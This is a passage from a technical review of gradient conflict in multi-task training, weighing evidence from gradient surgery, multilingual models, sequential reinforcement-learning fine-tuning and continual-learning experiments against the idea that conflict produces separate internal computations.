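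Rosenfeld and Risteski tested this account by giving the network a plain block of sky colour at successive stages of training. Its internal response to the block grew quickly, its predictions started to swing towards and away from "plane", and the response then slowly declined. Another network, trained with very small steps, did not oscillate, and its response to such features kept growing. They found similar patterns with small random batches, with other architectures and in text, where a colon often comes before either "the" or a line break. Their proof, for a two-layer linear network, covers the steepening but not the oscillation, and they only conjecture that opposing groups are a direct cause of the edge of stability.

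How the conflict ended matters most for internal structure. The toy network with targets of 1 and −1 could resolve its conflict with separate weights or with one weight and a task cue. The classifier, judging by its declining response to sky, instead relied less on the disputed feature and more on other signals. Strong conflict on shared weights can therefore lead a network to use those weights less, without developing a separate part for either group.

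### Later work on opposing examples

Research since 2023 has extended this picture and complicated it. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, looked for opposition between single tokens in language models of 14 to 472 million weights. Early in training, the loss of such a model abruptly begins to fall more slowly. To find out why, they measured how far the changes in loss on individual tokens, $\Delta\ell_i$, cancel out:

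$$D = 1 - \frac{\left|\sum_i \Delta\ell_i\right|}{\sum_i |\Delta\ell_i|} .$$

If one token's loss falls by 3 and another's rises by 1, $D$ is 0.5. During the slowdown, $D$ rose from 0.5 to 0.95, which alone makes progress ten times slower. The average size of the loss changes fell only by a factor of 1.5. A similar measure for the tokens' gradients was already high at the start of training and peaked at the slowdown.

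This is lasting cancellation within one task, predicting the next token. Tokens that have little to do with one another could produce values of $D$ this high, since a thousand changes of equal size and random sign would give about 0.975 on average. Mircea and colleagues describe the gradients as systematically opposed, but this much cancellation doesn't require opposition.

Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, went further and intervened in training. They trained a small network to distinguish cars from trucks and split the run in two when it reached the edge of stability. One branch continued unchanged, while the other used half the step size, which took it away from the edge. The branch at the edge learned artificially distorted images and mislabelled images faster than the other branch, and typical or ambiguous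 images more slowly. The effect also appeared with other architectures, but weakened as the number of classes grew.

The step size can change how long a gradient pattern lasts, regardless of how the groups of examples are related. As the network in the experiment approached the edge, the gradient of the distorted images came to align almost perfectly with the steepest direction of the loss. This alignment faded in the branch that stayed at the edge, but in the other branch it remained high until the loss surface had become steep enough for that branch to reach its own edge. Both branches had the same data and started from the same weights, so the difference came from the step size.

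One result fits the divided-network view a little better. In a simplified setting, Kwag and colleagues saw neurons specialize within a single task. These neurons were rarely active but responded strongly to the unusual group and fitted it selectively. However, the gradients inside that group reinforced one another, so agreement is at least as plausible a cause of the specialization as conflict.

Researchers still disagree about what causes loss spikes. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) attributes spikes under Adam to the way it rescales gradients, and describes the link between spikes and the edge of stability as not yet thoroughly investigated. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) partly supports the role of outliers. Fast spikes in language models were concentrated in a small fraction of tokens, and skipping those tokens removed the spikes, although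 the model then learned less well. But the kinds of token that mattered followed no obvious pattern, unlike the pairs of images with sky.

### What one measurement can establish

Li and colleagues found little conflict between languages, while Mircea and colleagues found heavy cancellation between tokens in similar models. Both can be right, because adding up a dataset's gradients removes any opposition inside it. Suppose that English and Hindi text each contain one token of each of two kinds, with gradients $(0.1, 1)$ and $(0.1, -1)$. The total for each language is $(0.2, 0)$, so the languages agree perfectly and the cosine is 1. Grouping the same four tokens by kind gives totals of $(0.2, 2)$ and $(0.2, -2)$, with a cosine of −0.98. The two results differ only because the researcher chose to count different things as tasks, since the network and the data are the same.

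The training method can alter the result too. Zhu and colleagues analyse tasks in which the gradient for each answer $k$ is a common direction $\mu$ plus a remainder $\epsilon_k$. Supervised fine-tuning averages these gradients, so $\mu$ survives in every task and keeps the cosine between tasks above a positive bound. Their reinforcement learning method weights each answer by $A_k$, which reflects how its reward compares with the average for its group. These weights sum to zero, so

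$$\sum_k A_k(\mu + \epsilon_k) = \mu\sum_k A_k + \sum_k A_k\epsilon_k = \sum_k A_k\epsilon_k ,$$

and the common direction drops out. Under these assumptions, the same model could have clearly aligned gradients for two tasks with one method and nearly orthogonal gradients with the other.

Comparisons between tasks are still informative when the method and the data stay the same. In *Revisit the Imbalance Optimization in Multi-task Learning* (2025), gradients appeared to be more similar between tasks of the same type, such as different kinds of image segmentation. This agrees with what Zhang and Cheng found for molecules.

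A negative inner product between two tasks' gradients at one step, if it is too large to be noise, shows that the tasks conflict at the current shared weights. It doesn't show whether they conflicted a thousand steps earlier or will conflict a thousand steps later, so a claim that conflict lasts needs a conflict rate measured over many steps.

Showing that the conflict is peculiar to two tasks requires a baseline from within each task. One could split each task's examples into groups that differ in content, such as planes and other things against the sky, and compute the cosines between the groups' gradients using batches of the same size. If the cosine between the tasks falls within the range of these cosines, there is no reason to think the boundary between the tasks matters. If it falls well below that range, the tasks probably do make different demands on the shared weights, but this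 would not show that the network meets those demands with separate parts.

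## Whether conflict predicts how joint training turns out

If gradient conflict determined what the finished network is like, it should at least predict how well that network performs. Performance is far easier to measure than internal structure, so there is much more evidence about it. A good deal of that evidence comes from attempts to improve joint training by removing conflict.

### The belief behind gradient surgery

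Yu and colleagues proposed that conflict is one of the main reasons why joint training can do worse than training on each task alone. Their remedy, gradient surgery, looks for pairs of task gradients with a negative cosine and subtracts from each gradient its component along the other, so that $g_A$ becomes

$$g_A - \frac{g_A\cdot g_B}{\|g_B\|^2}\,g_B .$$

The optimizer then updates the network using the sum of the altered gradients. Yu and colleagues reported gains on image tasks and an improvement of more than 30 percentage points in multi-task reinforcement learning.

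In the earlier example, with gradients $(1, 0)$ and $(-1.8, 2.4)$, a plain joint step raised A's loss because their sum had an inner product of −0.8 with $g_A$. Surgery changes the two gradients to $(0.64, 0.48)$ and $(0, 2.4)$. The new sum, $(0.64, 2.88)$, has a positive inner product with both original gradients, so a small step lowers both losses.

That sum also equals $2.8\,g_A + 1.2\,g_B$. With two conflicting tasks, surgery always gives

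$$\Big(1+|\cos\phi|\,\frac{\|g_B\|}{\|g_A\|}\Big)g_A + \Big(1+|\cos\phi|\,\frac{\|g_A\|}{\|g_B\|}\Big)g_B ,$$

which is what one would get by leaving the gradients alone and changing the weights of the two losses. The task with the shorter gradient gets the larger increase. If the gradients have equal lengths, both factors are the same, so surgery only makes the step longer. This makes it hard to say whether any benefit comes from removing conflict or from reweighting the tasks.

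Yu and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a surgical step leaves a lower total loss than an ordinary one. The gradients must conflict strongly and differ greatly in length, and the step size must be at least $2/(\ell - \xi M)$. Here $\ell$ is a lower limit on the curvature along the joint gradient, $M$ is an upper limit on curvature overall, and $\xi$ is a non-negative number that depends on the two gradients. The step size is therefore at least $2/\ell$. On a quadratic loss, an ordinary step that long does not reduce the total loss, so the theorem compares surgery with a step too long to help. Surgery may well help in other cases, since the conditions are sufficient and not necessary, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

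### Simply adding up the losses

*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compared gradient surgery and several related methods with simply minimizing the sum of the losses. The tests used overlapping digits, faces with 40 attributes, street scenes, and sets of 10 and 50 simulated robot tasks. No method consistently beat the plain sum. Earlier comparisons had favoured the special methods partly because the plain sum was trained without standard aids such as weight decay or well-scaled rewards. On the 50 robot tasks, surgery scored slightly higher on average, but the difference was not significant, and a run took more than a week with surgery compared with about 15 hours for the plain sum.

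Kurin and colleagues suggest that the special multi-task methods work partly as regularizers, which reduce overfitting. Gradient surgery, for instance, projects the gradients in a random order when there are more than two tasks, which adds noise to training. Liu and colleagues had already noticed that surgery needs this random order to work well, and took this as a hint that removing the conflicting part of a gradient may not always be right.

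The most telling test was of GradDrop, a method that randomly blocks entries of the task gradients to avoid conflicting signs. On the face attributes, a version that blocked entries at random regardless of sign did almost as well, so avoiding conflict can explain little of GradDrop's performance there.

Theory gives a reason to expect results like these in simple cases. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) points out that if the losses are convex (bowl-shaped), no algorithm can beat training to convergence with a well-chosen fixed weighting of them. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so for them the question is empirical. In *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*, Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023) trained a small network to recognize objects in six kinds of picture, including photographs, paintings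 and sketches. Average accuracy was 46.8% with equal weights, 48.0% with tuned weights and 42.8% with gradient surgery. The designers of surgery had not intended it for one task across several kinds of data. On eight groups of face attributes, a problem of the kind it was designed for, it came within 0.1 points of equal weights.

### Equal training loss, unequal accuracy

Removing conflict seldom helps much in these comparisons, but they don't show whether conflict predicts the outcome of joint training. Mueller and colleagues tested that more directly, on collections that included clothing images, everyday objects, face attributes, street scenes and eight language tasks. Each joint network had a shared encoder and a separate output head for every task. Within a collection, solo and joint runs used the same optimizer and number of steps, and every comparison used three random seeds.

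In the clothing experiment, Mueller and colleagues compared a second task meant to help the target task with one meant to hurt it. They split the images into two halves of 25,000, and the target task was to classify the first half. One joint network also learned the second half with its true labels, and another learned it with shuffled labels. As intended, the true labels improved accuracy on new images from the target task and the shuffled labels reduced it.

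They then plotted accuracy against training loss. If joint training reduced accuracy only by stopping the network from fitting the target task, solo and joint networks should be equally accurate at the same training loss. They were not, and the gap opened early. In the other collections too, clear gaps appeared at training losses of around 1 or 0.1, in some cases more than a million times the final loss. Joint networks generally ended with a higher training loss, so sharing did make the tasks harder to fit, but this could not explain the differences in accuracy, some of which favoured the joint networks.

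Mueller and colleagues next tried three other properties of training that researchers have linked to accuracy on new data: sharpness (how much the loss can rise when the weights change slightly), the size of the gradients early in training (measured by Fisher information), and how much the gradients of single examples vary. None of them distinguished tasks that joint training helped from those it hurt. Among the face attributes, joint training raised accuracy on "double chin" by 5.3 points and lowered it on "eyeglasses" by 1.2, yet sharpness rose by almost the same amount for both (0.33 and 0.32).

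To study conflict itself, they chose three target tasks from a set of 20 that each involve sorting pictures into five classes. They trained each target with random selections of the others, in groups of 2, 5, 10 or 20 tasks. In every epoch (a full pass through the data), they measured the cosine between the target's gradient and the joint gradient, averaged over 200 batches. A lower cosine, which means more conflict, was associated with greater sharpness, larger early gradients and more variation between examples, so conflict did predict worse optimization. But conflict had very little correlation with accuracy on new images. For the fish classification task, the group with the lowest cosine produced the most accurate network.

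This is the best direct evidence that conflict does not predict performance, but its measure of conflict also depends on the number of tasks. The joint gradient includes the target task's own gradient, so the cosine between them falls as the group grows, even if no two tasks conflict. With $K$ orthogonal gradients of equal length, the cosine is $1/\sqrt{K}$, which is 0.71 for two tasks and 0.22 for twenty. Each extra task also added about 2,500 images, which may have offset some of the harm from conflict. A cleaner test would fix the number of tasks and vary only which ones are included.

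Mueller and colleagues also compared surgery with the plain sum. On the same 20 tasks, surgery significantly changed the accuracy of four, not all in the same direction. On all four, the network's lowest training loss was higher with surgery. This fits Kurin and colleagues' claim that such methods can act like early stopping. But early stopping correlated little with which tasks improved, so it can't be the whole explanation either.

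### Counting conflicts

Royer and colleagues counted the share of task pairs that conflicted in each epoch. On the 40 face attributes, the model was usually poor when many pairs conflicted, as happened early in training, but models with few conflicts weren't necessarily good. Conflicts often became more common towards the end of training, while the loss was still falling. We should expect this from the stationarity argument, because the task gradients have to start cancelling as training settles.

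Model size also gives reason to doubt that conflict predicts how joint training turns out. Larger networks tended to benefit more from joint training, and some pairs went from losing to gaining as the network grew, but the amount of conflict hardly changed. The learning rate, by contrast, can change the amount of conflict a great deal. In a collection of scene-understanding tasks, the variance in the share of conflicting pairs was about 27 times as large across learning rates as across network widths.

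Conflict counts still had some use. Among the six kinds of picture, quick line drawings stood out both in their conflicts with the others and in their results from joint training. For molecules, Zhang and Cheng found a correlation of 0.71 between gradient similarity and the benefit of training on two toxicity tests together. Conflict may therefore help in choosing which tasks to train together when the network and the training method stay the same and, as Zhang and Cheng require, the tasks share their inputs.

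Joint training can also do harm without measurable conflict. In *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction*, the gradients for resistivity and hardness were practically orthogonal, yet the joint network's predictions explained 87% of the variation in hardness when it was trained with 5,000 resistivity samples and only 67% with all 52,388. The imbalance between the datasets is a more likely cause than conflict between the gradients.

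The training schedule also matters. Zhu and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on separate tasks produced strongly overlapping weight changes. Training on a mix of the four tasks' data raised scores by an average of 7.4% relative to the original model, while training on the tasks one after another lowered scores by 23.1%, mostly because accuracy on logic puzzles dropped from 31% to 9%. Both schedules used the same tasks and training method, so the overlap between tasks could not have predicted the outcome on its own.

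### Gradient size and learning gains

A large difference in length between the tasks' gradients might predict the outcome of joint training better than a conflict in their directions. The single-step expansion gives some reason to think so. A small step on one task alone improves it by about the step size times the squared length of its gradient, so tasks with long gradients should improve fastest.

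Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, compared gradient size with gains in reward in language models of 3 and 7 billion weights, trained with reinforcement learning on several tasks at once. In the larger model, the squared gradient for writing code was up to 15 times that for mathematics problems, but code had one of the smallest gains in reward. In a second set of tasks, simple arithmetic had squared gradients up to 33 times larger than those for harder mathematics, but it improved least in the second half of training. Larger gradients tended to go with larger gains within a single task, but not between tasks.

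Wu and colleagues also let gradient size decide how often the model trained on each task, with a minimum share of 10% per task. Across three models and two sets of tasks, average accuracy was lower than with equal shares in five of the six comparisons. They conclude that gradient size is an unreliable guide to what a model will learn, not that large gradients are a bad sign. Sampling noise may be part of the reason, since tasks can differ in how noisy their gradients are. If the random error in a gradient is six times as long as the true gradient, the measured squared length will average 37 times the true value.

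### Surgery one module at a time

More recently, Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) reported in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* that removing conflict does help large language models. They apply gradient surgery separately to each building block of a model, such as the attention weights of one layer. They call these blocks modules, whether or not a block serves one task more than another. Because conflict varies across blocks, they reason, a conflict in one should not alter updates to the others.

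They trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, by reinforcement learning on mathematics and open-ended chat. In a further experiment they added a third task, following precise instructions. The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks:

| Training | Llama, two tasks | Qwen, two tasks | Llama, three tasks | Qwen, three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mixing | 25.9 | 40.4 | 27.3 | 44.6 |
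| Surgery on the whole gradient | 30.1 | 44.2 | 30.3 | 43.0 |
| Surgery block by block | 30.2 | 44.9 | 32.6 | 45.0 |

The gains of 4.3 and 4.5 points over plain mixing on two tasks are substantial, and they are the strongest evidence here that conflict can limit a model's performance. Whole-gradient surgery alone produced most of that gain. Block-by-block surgery was clearly better only with three tasks, where it beat whole-gradient surgery by 2.3 points for Llama and 2.0 for Qwen. For Qwen, however, whole-gradient surgery had done worse than plain mixing, so block-by-block surgery beat plain mixing by only 0.4 points. Cai and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

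The gains were also uneven. For Qwen on two tasks, about two-thirds of the improvement came from one chat benchmark, where the score rose from 26.2 to 59.3. A model trained only on chat scored 57.2, so surgery recovered the chat performance lost through mixing. Average mathematics scores changed by about a point or less in both models.

This pattern could mean that surgery removed a real obstacle to learning chat, or that chat had too little weight in the mixture. With two tasks, surgery within a block amounts to giving that block its own loss weights and step length, which change from step to step. Cai and colleagues varied the proportions of mathematics and chat data and found that even with 90% mathematics, the mixed model fell short of a model trained on mathematics alone. A simple change of proportions therefore does not remove the trade-off, but this does not rule out the more flexible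 reweighting that surgery performs.

A control like the one for GradDrop would apply the same scaling factors to the wrong blocks or at the wrong steps. This would keep the changes in weight and step length but break their connection with conflict. If the gains remained, conflict would not explain them. Cai and colleagues report no such control. They did find that leaving the normalization layers out of surgery sharply reduced both mathematics and chat scores, although these layers contain the fewest weights. Normalization layers regulate the scale of activity throughout the model, so this result suggests that scale may matter as much as competition between skills.

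### From performance to structure

Even if better experiments showed that conflict predicts performance very well, they would not show how the network is organized, because networks with very different structures can get the same score. Poor results on two tasks might come from a network that divided its units between the tasks and left too few for each. They might also come from one shared mechanism that compromises between the tasks, like the toy network with a single weight at $w = 0$. Good results are also ambiguous, since the toy network with separate weights and the one with a task cue both reached zero loss.

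Performance can also stay nearly the same while structure changes a great deal. Dobs and colleagues could not tell from accuracy alone whether their shared network for faces and objects had developed specialized parts, so they had to examine its internals.

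## Whether interfering updates mean separate computations

To judge whether interference is evidence of separate computation, researchers have to examine both the interference during training and the trained model's internal structure. They have done this, at least in part, for three kinds of network: a language model that learned several skills one after another, models that handle many languages, and small networks that learn two tasks in turn.

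### Mathematics damaged by question answering

The fullest account comes from Ding and colleagues, who trained a language model on four skills in turn by reinforcement learning. The model had 4 billion weights, and they tested every skill after each stage:

| After training on | Code | Mathematics | Questions | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (original model) | 29.57 | 43.19 | 60.64 | 82.44 |
| Code | 52.67 | 59.63 | 60.89 | 82.40 |
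| Mathematics | 50.69 | 66.49 | 60.52 | 81.44 |
| Question answering | 50.99 | 59.90 | 62.34 | 81.79 |
| Creative writing | 50.47 | 57.66 | 62.34 | 86.52 |

The model's mathematics score fell 8.83 points after the mathematics training stage, and about three-quarters of that drop came while the model trained on question answering. Its code score fell about 2 points after the code stage, and its question-answering score didn't fall.

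The gradients showed little sign of this damage. In a separate run on all four skills together, the full gradients for mathematics and question answering were nearly orthogonal, and even the attention and feedforward blocks that conflicted steadily had small cosines. That run also passed through different weights, so its cosines do not describe the gradients at the weights where the damage happened.

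Other researchers have concluded from near-zero cosines that tasks need separate weights. *Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL* (2026) compares the tokens a language model produces when reasoning with those it produces when calling external tools. Gradients from the same kind of token pointed in similar directions across different attempts, while gradients from the two kinds were nearly orthogonal. The paper therefore proposes that training send them to separate parameters. The comparison within each kind is a good baseline, but orthogonal gradients do not oppose each other. If both have length 1, a small step along their average lowers each loss at half the rate of a step on that task alone. The slower progress might be a reason to take longer steps, but it is a weak reason to divide the network.

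In the four-skill model, the effect of question-answering training on mathematics also depended on when the model received that training. When Ding and colleagues trained the original model on question answering alone, its mathematics score rose from 43.19 to 55.31. After the model had learned mathematics, the same kind of training lowered the score by 6.59. Some of the early gain may come from learning the answer format, since training in both domains rewards the model for putting a correct final answer in a box. Even so, the effect depended on what the model already knew, so neither result shows a fixed fact about how the network separates the two domains.

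### Changed neurons and active neurons

Four models were each trained on a single domain, and in each one between 77% and 89% of the weights changed by less than $10^{-7}$. The neurons that changed most also differed between domains. This evidence alone might suggest that skills are separate within the model.

The most active neurons overlapped much more. Mathematics and question answering had the highest Jaccard overlap of any pair, at 0.515, while creative writing overlapped with the other three at only 0.263 to 0.296. Mathematics and question answering also interfered with each other the most, which is the opposite of what one would expect if interference were a sign of separate parts.

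Interference should need shared activity because a feedforward neuron affects the rest of the network through its outgoing weights. If training on question answering changes one of these weights by $\Delta$, the signal it carries during a mathematics problem changes by $\Delta$ times the neuron's activity on that problem. Changing the outgoing weights of a neuron that is inactive on mathematics therefore cannot interfere with mathematics in this way. The gradient on an outgoing weight is also proportional to the neuron's activity, so training tends to change neurons that are active. This may be why 97% of the neurons changed heavily by both domains were also among the most active on both.

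Shared activity does not determine whether the effect is harmful, though. Code and mathematics also shared many active neurons, and code training raised the original model's mathematics score by over 16 points. Ding and colleagues found that, in neurons heavily changed by both code and mathematics training, the two sets of changes pointed in similar directions at every depth. In neurons heavily changed by both mathematics and question-answering training, the changes opposed each other on average in layers 3 to 6 and agreed in layers 14 to 21.

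The overlap doesn't prove that the domains share a computation either. Ding and colleagues ranked neurons by their average activity over all the tokens in a text, so a neuron that responds to ordinary English sentences or to the layout of an answer would rank highly in both domains. Even the sets of neurons for creative writing and mathematics overlapped about five times as much as random sets would.

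### Slope, curvature and a partial repair

Training can greatly increase the loss on an earlier task even when the gradients hardly conflict. Ding and colleagues explain this with an exact formula for the change in the earlier task's loss, which adds a slope term to a term for the curvature averaged along the path.

Suppose a network has two weights, its mathematics loss is $\tfrac12(100x^2 + y^2)$, and mathematics training has brought it to the minimum at $(0, 0)$. Later training moves it to $(0.1, 0.5)$. The mathematics gradient is zero at the minimum, so the slope term is zero and no other task's gradient could have conflicted with it there. The loss still rises by $0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625$. The change in $x$ accounts for 4% of the squared length of the move but 80% of the rise in loss. Undoing that change would repair most of the harm and leave most of the later training in place.

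To find such changes in the real model, Ding and colleagues gave every feedforward neuron a score combining how active it was on both domains, how much question-answering training had changed it, and how far the changes for the two domains opposed each other. They then reset the highest-scoring neurons to their values from before question-answering training, without any further training. The budget below is the share of the model they reset.

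| Neurons chosen by | Budget | Mathematics loss recovered | Change in question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 1.3% | −6.3% | +0.01 |
| Activity and size of change | 1.3% | 9.6% | +0.04 |
| Activity and opposition | 1.3% | 9.9% | −0.05 |
| Size of change and opposition | 1.3% | 18.3% | +0.04 |
| All three | 1.3% | 20.4% | −0.06 |
| Joint selection, with attention weights | 9.8% | 57.4% | −0.13 |

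Leaving out opposition roughly halved the recovery. This supports those who take conflict seriously, because local opposition between the domains' weight changes helped locate the damage, even though the cosine between the full gradients was uninformative. Leaving out activity made little difference, perhaps because heavily changed neurons were mostly active anyway.

The last column is more relevant to whether the computations are separate. The largest reversal recovered over half of the mathematics loss and lost only about 7% of what question answering had gained. If the two tasks had required different weight settings, repairing mathematics should have damaged question answering in proportion. Most of the harmful changes seem to have been of little use to question answering.

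Briefly training the final model further on mathematics did better still, raising its mathematics score from 57.66 to 66.04. Code and question answering rose slightly, and writing fell by about half a point. On every skill, the resulting model came within two points of a model trained on that skill alone. One set of weights could therefore perform well in all four domains, whether through shared mechanisms or separate circuits.

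The curvature explanation is less well supported than the repair. At the end of the mathematics stage, the mathematics loss curved 4.5 to 7.4 times as sharply along the selected changes as along random ones with similar numbers of units. But the curvature along the selected changes became negative later in question-answering training. The formula requires the average curvature over the whole path, which Ding and colleagues did not measure, so the relative sizes of the slope and curvature terms are unknown. All the scores come from single training runs, although a model from another family showed a smaller drop in score and a similar recovery.

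### Conflict between languages

A model that handles many languages could use one system for grammar and meaning, or a separate system for each language. Early work looked mainly at how languages interfere with each other. Wang, Lipton and Tsvetkov (2020), in *On Negative Interference in Multilingual Models*, trained small models on English and one other language, and compared them with models trained on the other language alone. At finding names in text, the single-language models averaged 86.9 across six languages and the bilingual ones 84.7. Swahili was an exception, apparently because its single-language model overfitted its very small training set.

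They also measured the gradients every ten steps. Early in training, the cosines between Arabic and English gradients and between French and English gradients were negative, while the cosine between two batches of English text was positive. The gap was smaller later in training. Arabic, which is more distant from English, conflicted with it more than French did.

Unusually, they then looked for structure in the same models. They froze a bilingual model's weights and learned separately for each language which groups of weights the model could do without. Many groups were important to both languages. But the groups least important to Arabic were mostly still important to English, so the model also had some language-specific capacity. Lower layers were more shared than upper ones, and attention weights more than feedforward weights.

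The same networks therefore showed both early conflict and a partly divided set of weights. This is about the strongest support that the multilingual evidence gives the divided-network view, and Wang, Lipton and Tsvetkov suggest that languages compete for capacity. However, they did not check whether the conflict had occurred in the weights that later served only one language. Much of each model also remained shared despite the conflict, though weights that are important to both languages may not do the same thing in each.

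Giving each language its own feedforward layers reduced interference and raised the average score on names from 84.7 to 86.5. But the models lost most of their ability to transfer what they had learned about the task from one language to another. After fine-tuning on English examples only, the ordinary bilingual models scored 57.4 on the other languages, while the separated ones scored 13.8. Part of this drop probably occurred because fine-tuning on English does not train the other language's layers. Still, the ordinary models had evidently learned feedforward layers that both languages could use, even though the two languages' gradients had conflicted early on.

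In *Gradient Vaccine*, Wang, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2020) extended the gradient measurements to translation between English and 25 languages. They computed every gradient on the same 3,000 sentences, translated into each language, so differences in subject matter could not explain the results. Closely related languages had more similar gradients, and grouping the languages by the cosine similarity of their gradients produced recognizable families.

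The signs of the cosines varied within a single model, though. During training, the cosine between the gradients for English-to-French and English-to-Hindi translation went from positive to negative in the first layer of the decoder, which produces the translation. It went from negative to positive in the first layer of the encoder, which processes the English sentence. If a negative cosine meant separate computation, the computations for the two languages would have been separating in the decoder layer while merging in the encoder layer. That is possible, but *Gradient Vaccine* contains no ablations that could confirm it. More recent measurements, such as those in *PiKE*, have found less conflict between languages.

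*Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that introducing languages in stages changed the course of training but did not reduce interference or improve final performance.

### Shared grammar and language-specific parts

The later evidence about internal structure comes from different models. Several studies have found that the first and last layers are more specific to each language and the middle layers are more shared. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports this pattern even in a small model trained on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English to act as a common language. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) describes neurons that move information between language-specific representations and a shared representation of meaning. *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized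 Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) accepts this pattern and also attributes interference between languages to conflicting gradients, so at least some researchers consider gradient conflict compatible with shared middle layers.

For grammar, the most detailed comparison is by Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*. They studied how six language models make a verb agree with its subject in 29 languages. A prompt asked for the present tense of a verb and ended with a pronoun, such as the Spanish for "I" or "he". The researchers ran the model on both versions, then replaced the output of one attention head in the first run with its output from the second. If this moved the model's preference from the "I" form of the verb towards the "he" form, the head had carried information about the subject. Writing $\Delta$ for the model's preference for the "he"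 form over the "I" form, they scored each head by

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{replaced}} - \Delta_{\text{I}}}{\Delta_{\text{he}} - \Delta_{\text{I}}},$$

which is 0 if the replacement does nothing and 1 if it fully restores the "he" preference.

Each language thus has a map of head scores in each model, and Gidi and colleagues correlated these maps between languages. Among languages whose verbs change with the subject, the average correlation was 0.59, ranging from 0.50 to 0.69 depending on the change of person or number. They also used a broader score that works for languages without such verb changes. On that score, languages whose verbs change with the subject resembled one another much more than they resembled Chinese or Swedish, whose verbs do not. English verbs change only after subjects like "he" or "she", and English resembled the languages with verb changes more in those cases than in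 others. The sharing therefore seems to depend on the grammatical operation and not just on which language it is.

The heads also attended to similar parts of the prompt across languages, with a similarity of about 0.93. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because it compares only how much attention went to the pronoun, the verb and everything else. The study covers attention heads and not the feedforward layers, and it uses only prompts that the model completed correctly. It is good evidence of shared routing of information about the subject, and weaker evidence that the whole computation is the same. (How much two circuits appear to overlap also depends on the unit of comparison, since *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) finds large overlaps between tasks for whole components and small ones for single neurons.)

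Gidi and colleagues also examined eight checkpoints of a BLOOM model with 1.7 billion weights, from step 1,000 to step 300,000. For this piece of grammar, the similarity between languages tended to increase over training, early for some pairs and gradually for others. On the divided-network view, one would instead expect competing languages to become less similar as training goes on.

Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, looked for both shared and separate parts by disabling them. In six models, they identified weights that were important for English, Chinese and French, and others that were important mainly for one of the three. They measured importance by multiplying each weight by its gradient during fine-tuning. When they set the top 1% of the shared weights to zero in one model,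 its perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts text, rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. Its scores on tests of how well it represented sentence structure got worse in all three languages.

Removing the weights specific to one language did more limited damage. Cui and colleagues also used the models' representations to predict brain scans of 112 people listening to a story in their native language. Removing the shared core reduced prediction accuracy by about 60%, while removing language-specific weights mainly affected predictions for speakers of the matching language.

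They conclude that the models have a shared backbone with specialized parts embedded in it. The selective damage is good evidence for the specialized parts. The collapse after removing the shared core is harder to interpret, because a model may depend on those weights for a basic function, such as keeping its activity at a workable scale, without using them for a shared computation about language.

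Neither Gidi and colleagues nor Cui and colleagues measured gradient conflict between languages. Researchers found early conflict in small models from 2020, and found shared grammar heads or a shared core in much larger, newer models. Together, these findings don't show that languages in a single network first conflicted and then came to share structure.

### Small networks that learn two tasks in turn

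With small networks, researchers can vary the tasks and the starting weights separately. *When Does Structure Matter in Continual Learning?* (Korte, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) and a workshop version with an additional author, *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning* (Korte, Adriano and colleagues, 2026), describe networks that learned where plants belong on a circular dial. Each plant has a summer position and a winter position, and the task's rule is the fixed angle between them. The networks learned task A with six plants, then task B with six new ones, and then returned to task A. Task B's rule was the same as A's, slightly different or very different.

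One design was a single recurrent network of 50 units. The other had two modules of 25 units, one for each task's plants, and both modules fed a common output layer. Before training, the researchers multiplied all the weights by a factor between 0.001 and 2. Large initial weights tend to leave a network's internal representations close to their random starting point, while small ones force it to build representations during training.

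Both designs learned both tasks almost perfectly. In the single network, interference grew as the starting weights got smaller and was low when the two rules were the same. Its accuracy dropped most on the return to task A when the rules were very different. A shift towards B's rule causes larger errors when the rules are further apart, so accuracy alone does not show how strongly the network has confused them. The modular network showed little interference under any condition.

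The papers measured all of this in behaviour. To separate confusion between the rules from general forgetting, they fitted the network's answers on its return to task A with a mixture of two distributions, one centred on each task's rule, and defined interference as one minus the share assigned to A's rule. They did not report whether the task gradients conflicted. *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* measured gradients in an even simpler system. The cosines between the gradients of partly similar tasks varied considerably over training, partly because a gradient becomes small near a compromise between the tasks.

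The representations changed along with the behaviour. With small starting weights, the hidden activity of both designs varied in far fewer independent directions. A short calculation suggests why this should increase interference. For a plant $i$ of task A and a plant $j$ of task B, the gradient on the output weights is the output error $e$ times the hidden activity $h$, so the inner product is

$$(e_i\cdot e_j)\,(h_i\cdot h_j).$$

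With large starting weights, the hidden patterns for different plants are close to random. With 50 units, the cosine between two random patterns is typically about 0.14, so learning one plant barely affects another. If all twelve plants use the same few directions, the second factor is much larger, and learning B helps or harms A depending on whether their errors agree. So interference is strongest where the tasks share most of their representation.

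Korte and colleagues' measurements of geometry support the same conclusion. In the single network with small starting weights, where interference was worst, the two tasks' activity stayed entangled. In the modular network, they report a graded arrangement in which tasks with the same rule used closely aligned directions and tasks with very different rules used more separate ones.

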